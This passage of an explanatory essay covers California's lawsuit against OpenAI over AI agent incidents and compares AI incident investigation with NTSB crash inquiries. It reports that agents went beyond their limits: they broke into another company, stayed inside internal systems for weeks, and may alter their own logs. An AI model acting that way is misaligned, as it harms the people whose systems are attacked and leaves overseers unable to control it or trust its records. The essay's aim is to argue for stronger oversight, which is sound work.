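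Bonta's office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about the 80 incidents. The complaint describes OpenAI's response to the state's subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts", along with redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which takes the quotation from CyberScoop. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the Attorney General, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

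If the state's description is accurate, it shows that a subpoena may produce little at first. A company can object that a demand is too broad or covers privileged material, and the state then has to ask a court to enforce it. A lawsuit also lets the state demand internal documents and question employees under oath during discovery, the stage when each side must provide evidence. A judge can order OpenAI to comply and penalise it if it doesn't.

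Discovery could cover subjects OpenAI excluded from the outside investigation, such as the adequacy of its safeguards, which is central to the state's case. California could seek the alerts staff received in June and the messages in which they decided not to stop the run. In principle, it could also ask for tests of the encrypted research model.

A lawsuit is a poor substitute for regular inspection. It usually starts after someone has noticed harm, and it can take years. It can't recover records that no longer exist, although a company must generally preserve relevant evidence once it expects to be sued. Judges often keep trade secrets confidential, and the two sides may settle before any evidence becomes public.

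According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state wants OpenAI to implement monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. The court might count violations differently, but the requested changes to OpenAI's practices and the state's demand that it give up profits from the conduct probably matter more. An order requiring monitoring would be more useful if it let someone outside OpenAI check that the monitoring worked.

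### Comparison with air-accident investigations

Some critics of the Hugging Face investigation had in mind the model of an air-accident investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The biggest difference between the two is who controls the inquiry.

| | NTSB investigation of an airliner crash | Outside investigation of OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the investigators? | A federal agency, whose five board members the president nominates and the Senate confirms | METR and Redwood supplied them, by agreement with OpenAI |
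| What can they compel? | Records, testimony and access to wreckage, with subpoenas if necessary | Nothing |
| Who controls publication? | The agency, within legal limits such as a ban on releasing cockpit voice recordings | OpenAI could redact almost anything that wasn't already public |
| Which records must exist? | Flight data and cockpit voice recordings | None, under the agreement |

National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators and investigators of AI incidents both have to reconstruct events from machine records, and both need the company's help to understand complicated equipment. The NTSB lets manufacturers and airlines contribute technical experts but excludes their lawyers and insurers, and it leads the investigation and writes the conclusions itself. Federal law also bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes companies less reluctant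 to discuss mistakes. An agency for AI incidents could adopt these rules.

The NTSB's handling of cockpit recordings would also suit raw chains of thought. The NTSB can't release the audio, but it can publish relevant parts of a transcript. An AI agency could likewise keep most of an agent's reasoning confidential and publish the passages that explain an incident. The agency, rather than the company, would choose those passages.

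Internal AI incidents are easier to hide than airliner crashes, so an AI agency could not count on learning of them, as the NTSB usually can with crashes. Outsiders learned of the July attack because the agents broke into another company. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's systems, as some did for weeks, the public might have known only what OpenAI chose to disclose. An AI agency would therefore need companies to report internal incidents, and a way to find the ones they missed or concealed. Resident inspectors would help, especially with real-time access to monitoring data, which Kwon and Casper note that US nuclear inspectors have.

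Crash investigators also have recorders built to survive an accident, which regulators require airliners to carry. AI companies design their own logs, and agents may be able to alter them. The NTSB faced a similar problem after a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024. Investigators wanted to know who had worked on the panel at Boeing's plant. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that March that Boeing couldn't find any records of the work, and that security footage from the plant had been overwritten. The agency's power to demand the records didn't help because they didn't exist. An AI agency with the same powers would face this problem regularly unless the law also specified which agent records companies had to keep, for how long, and who outside the company would hold the means to check them.
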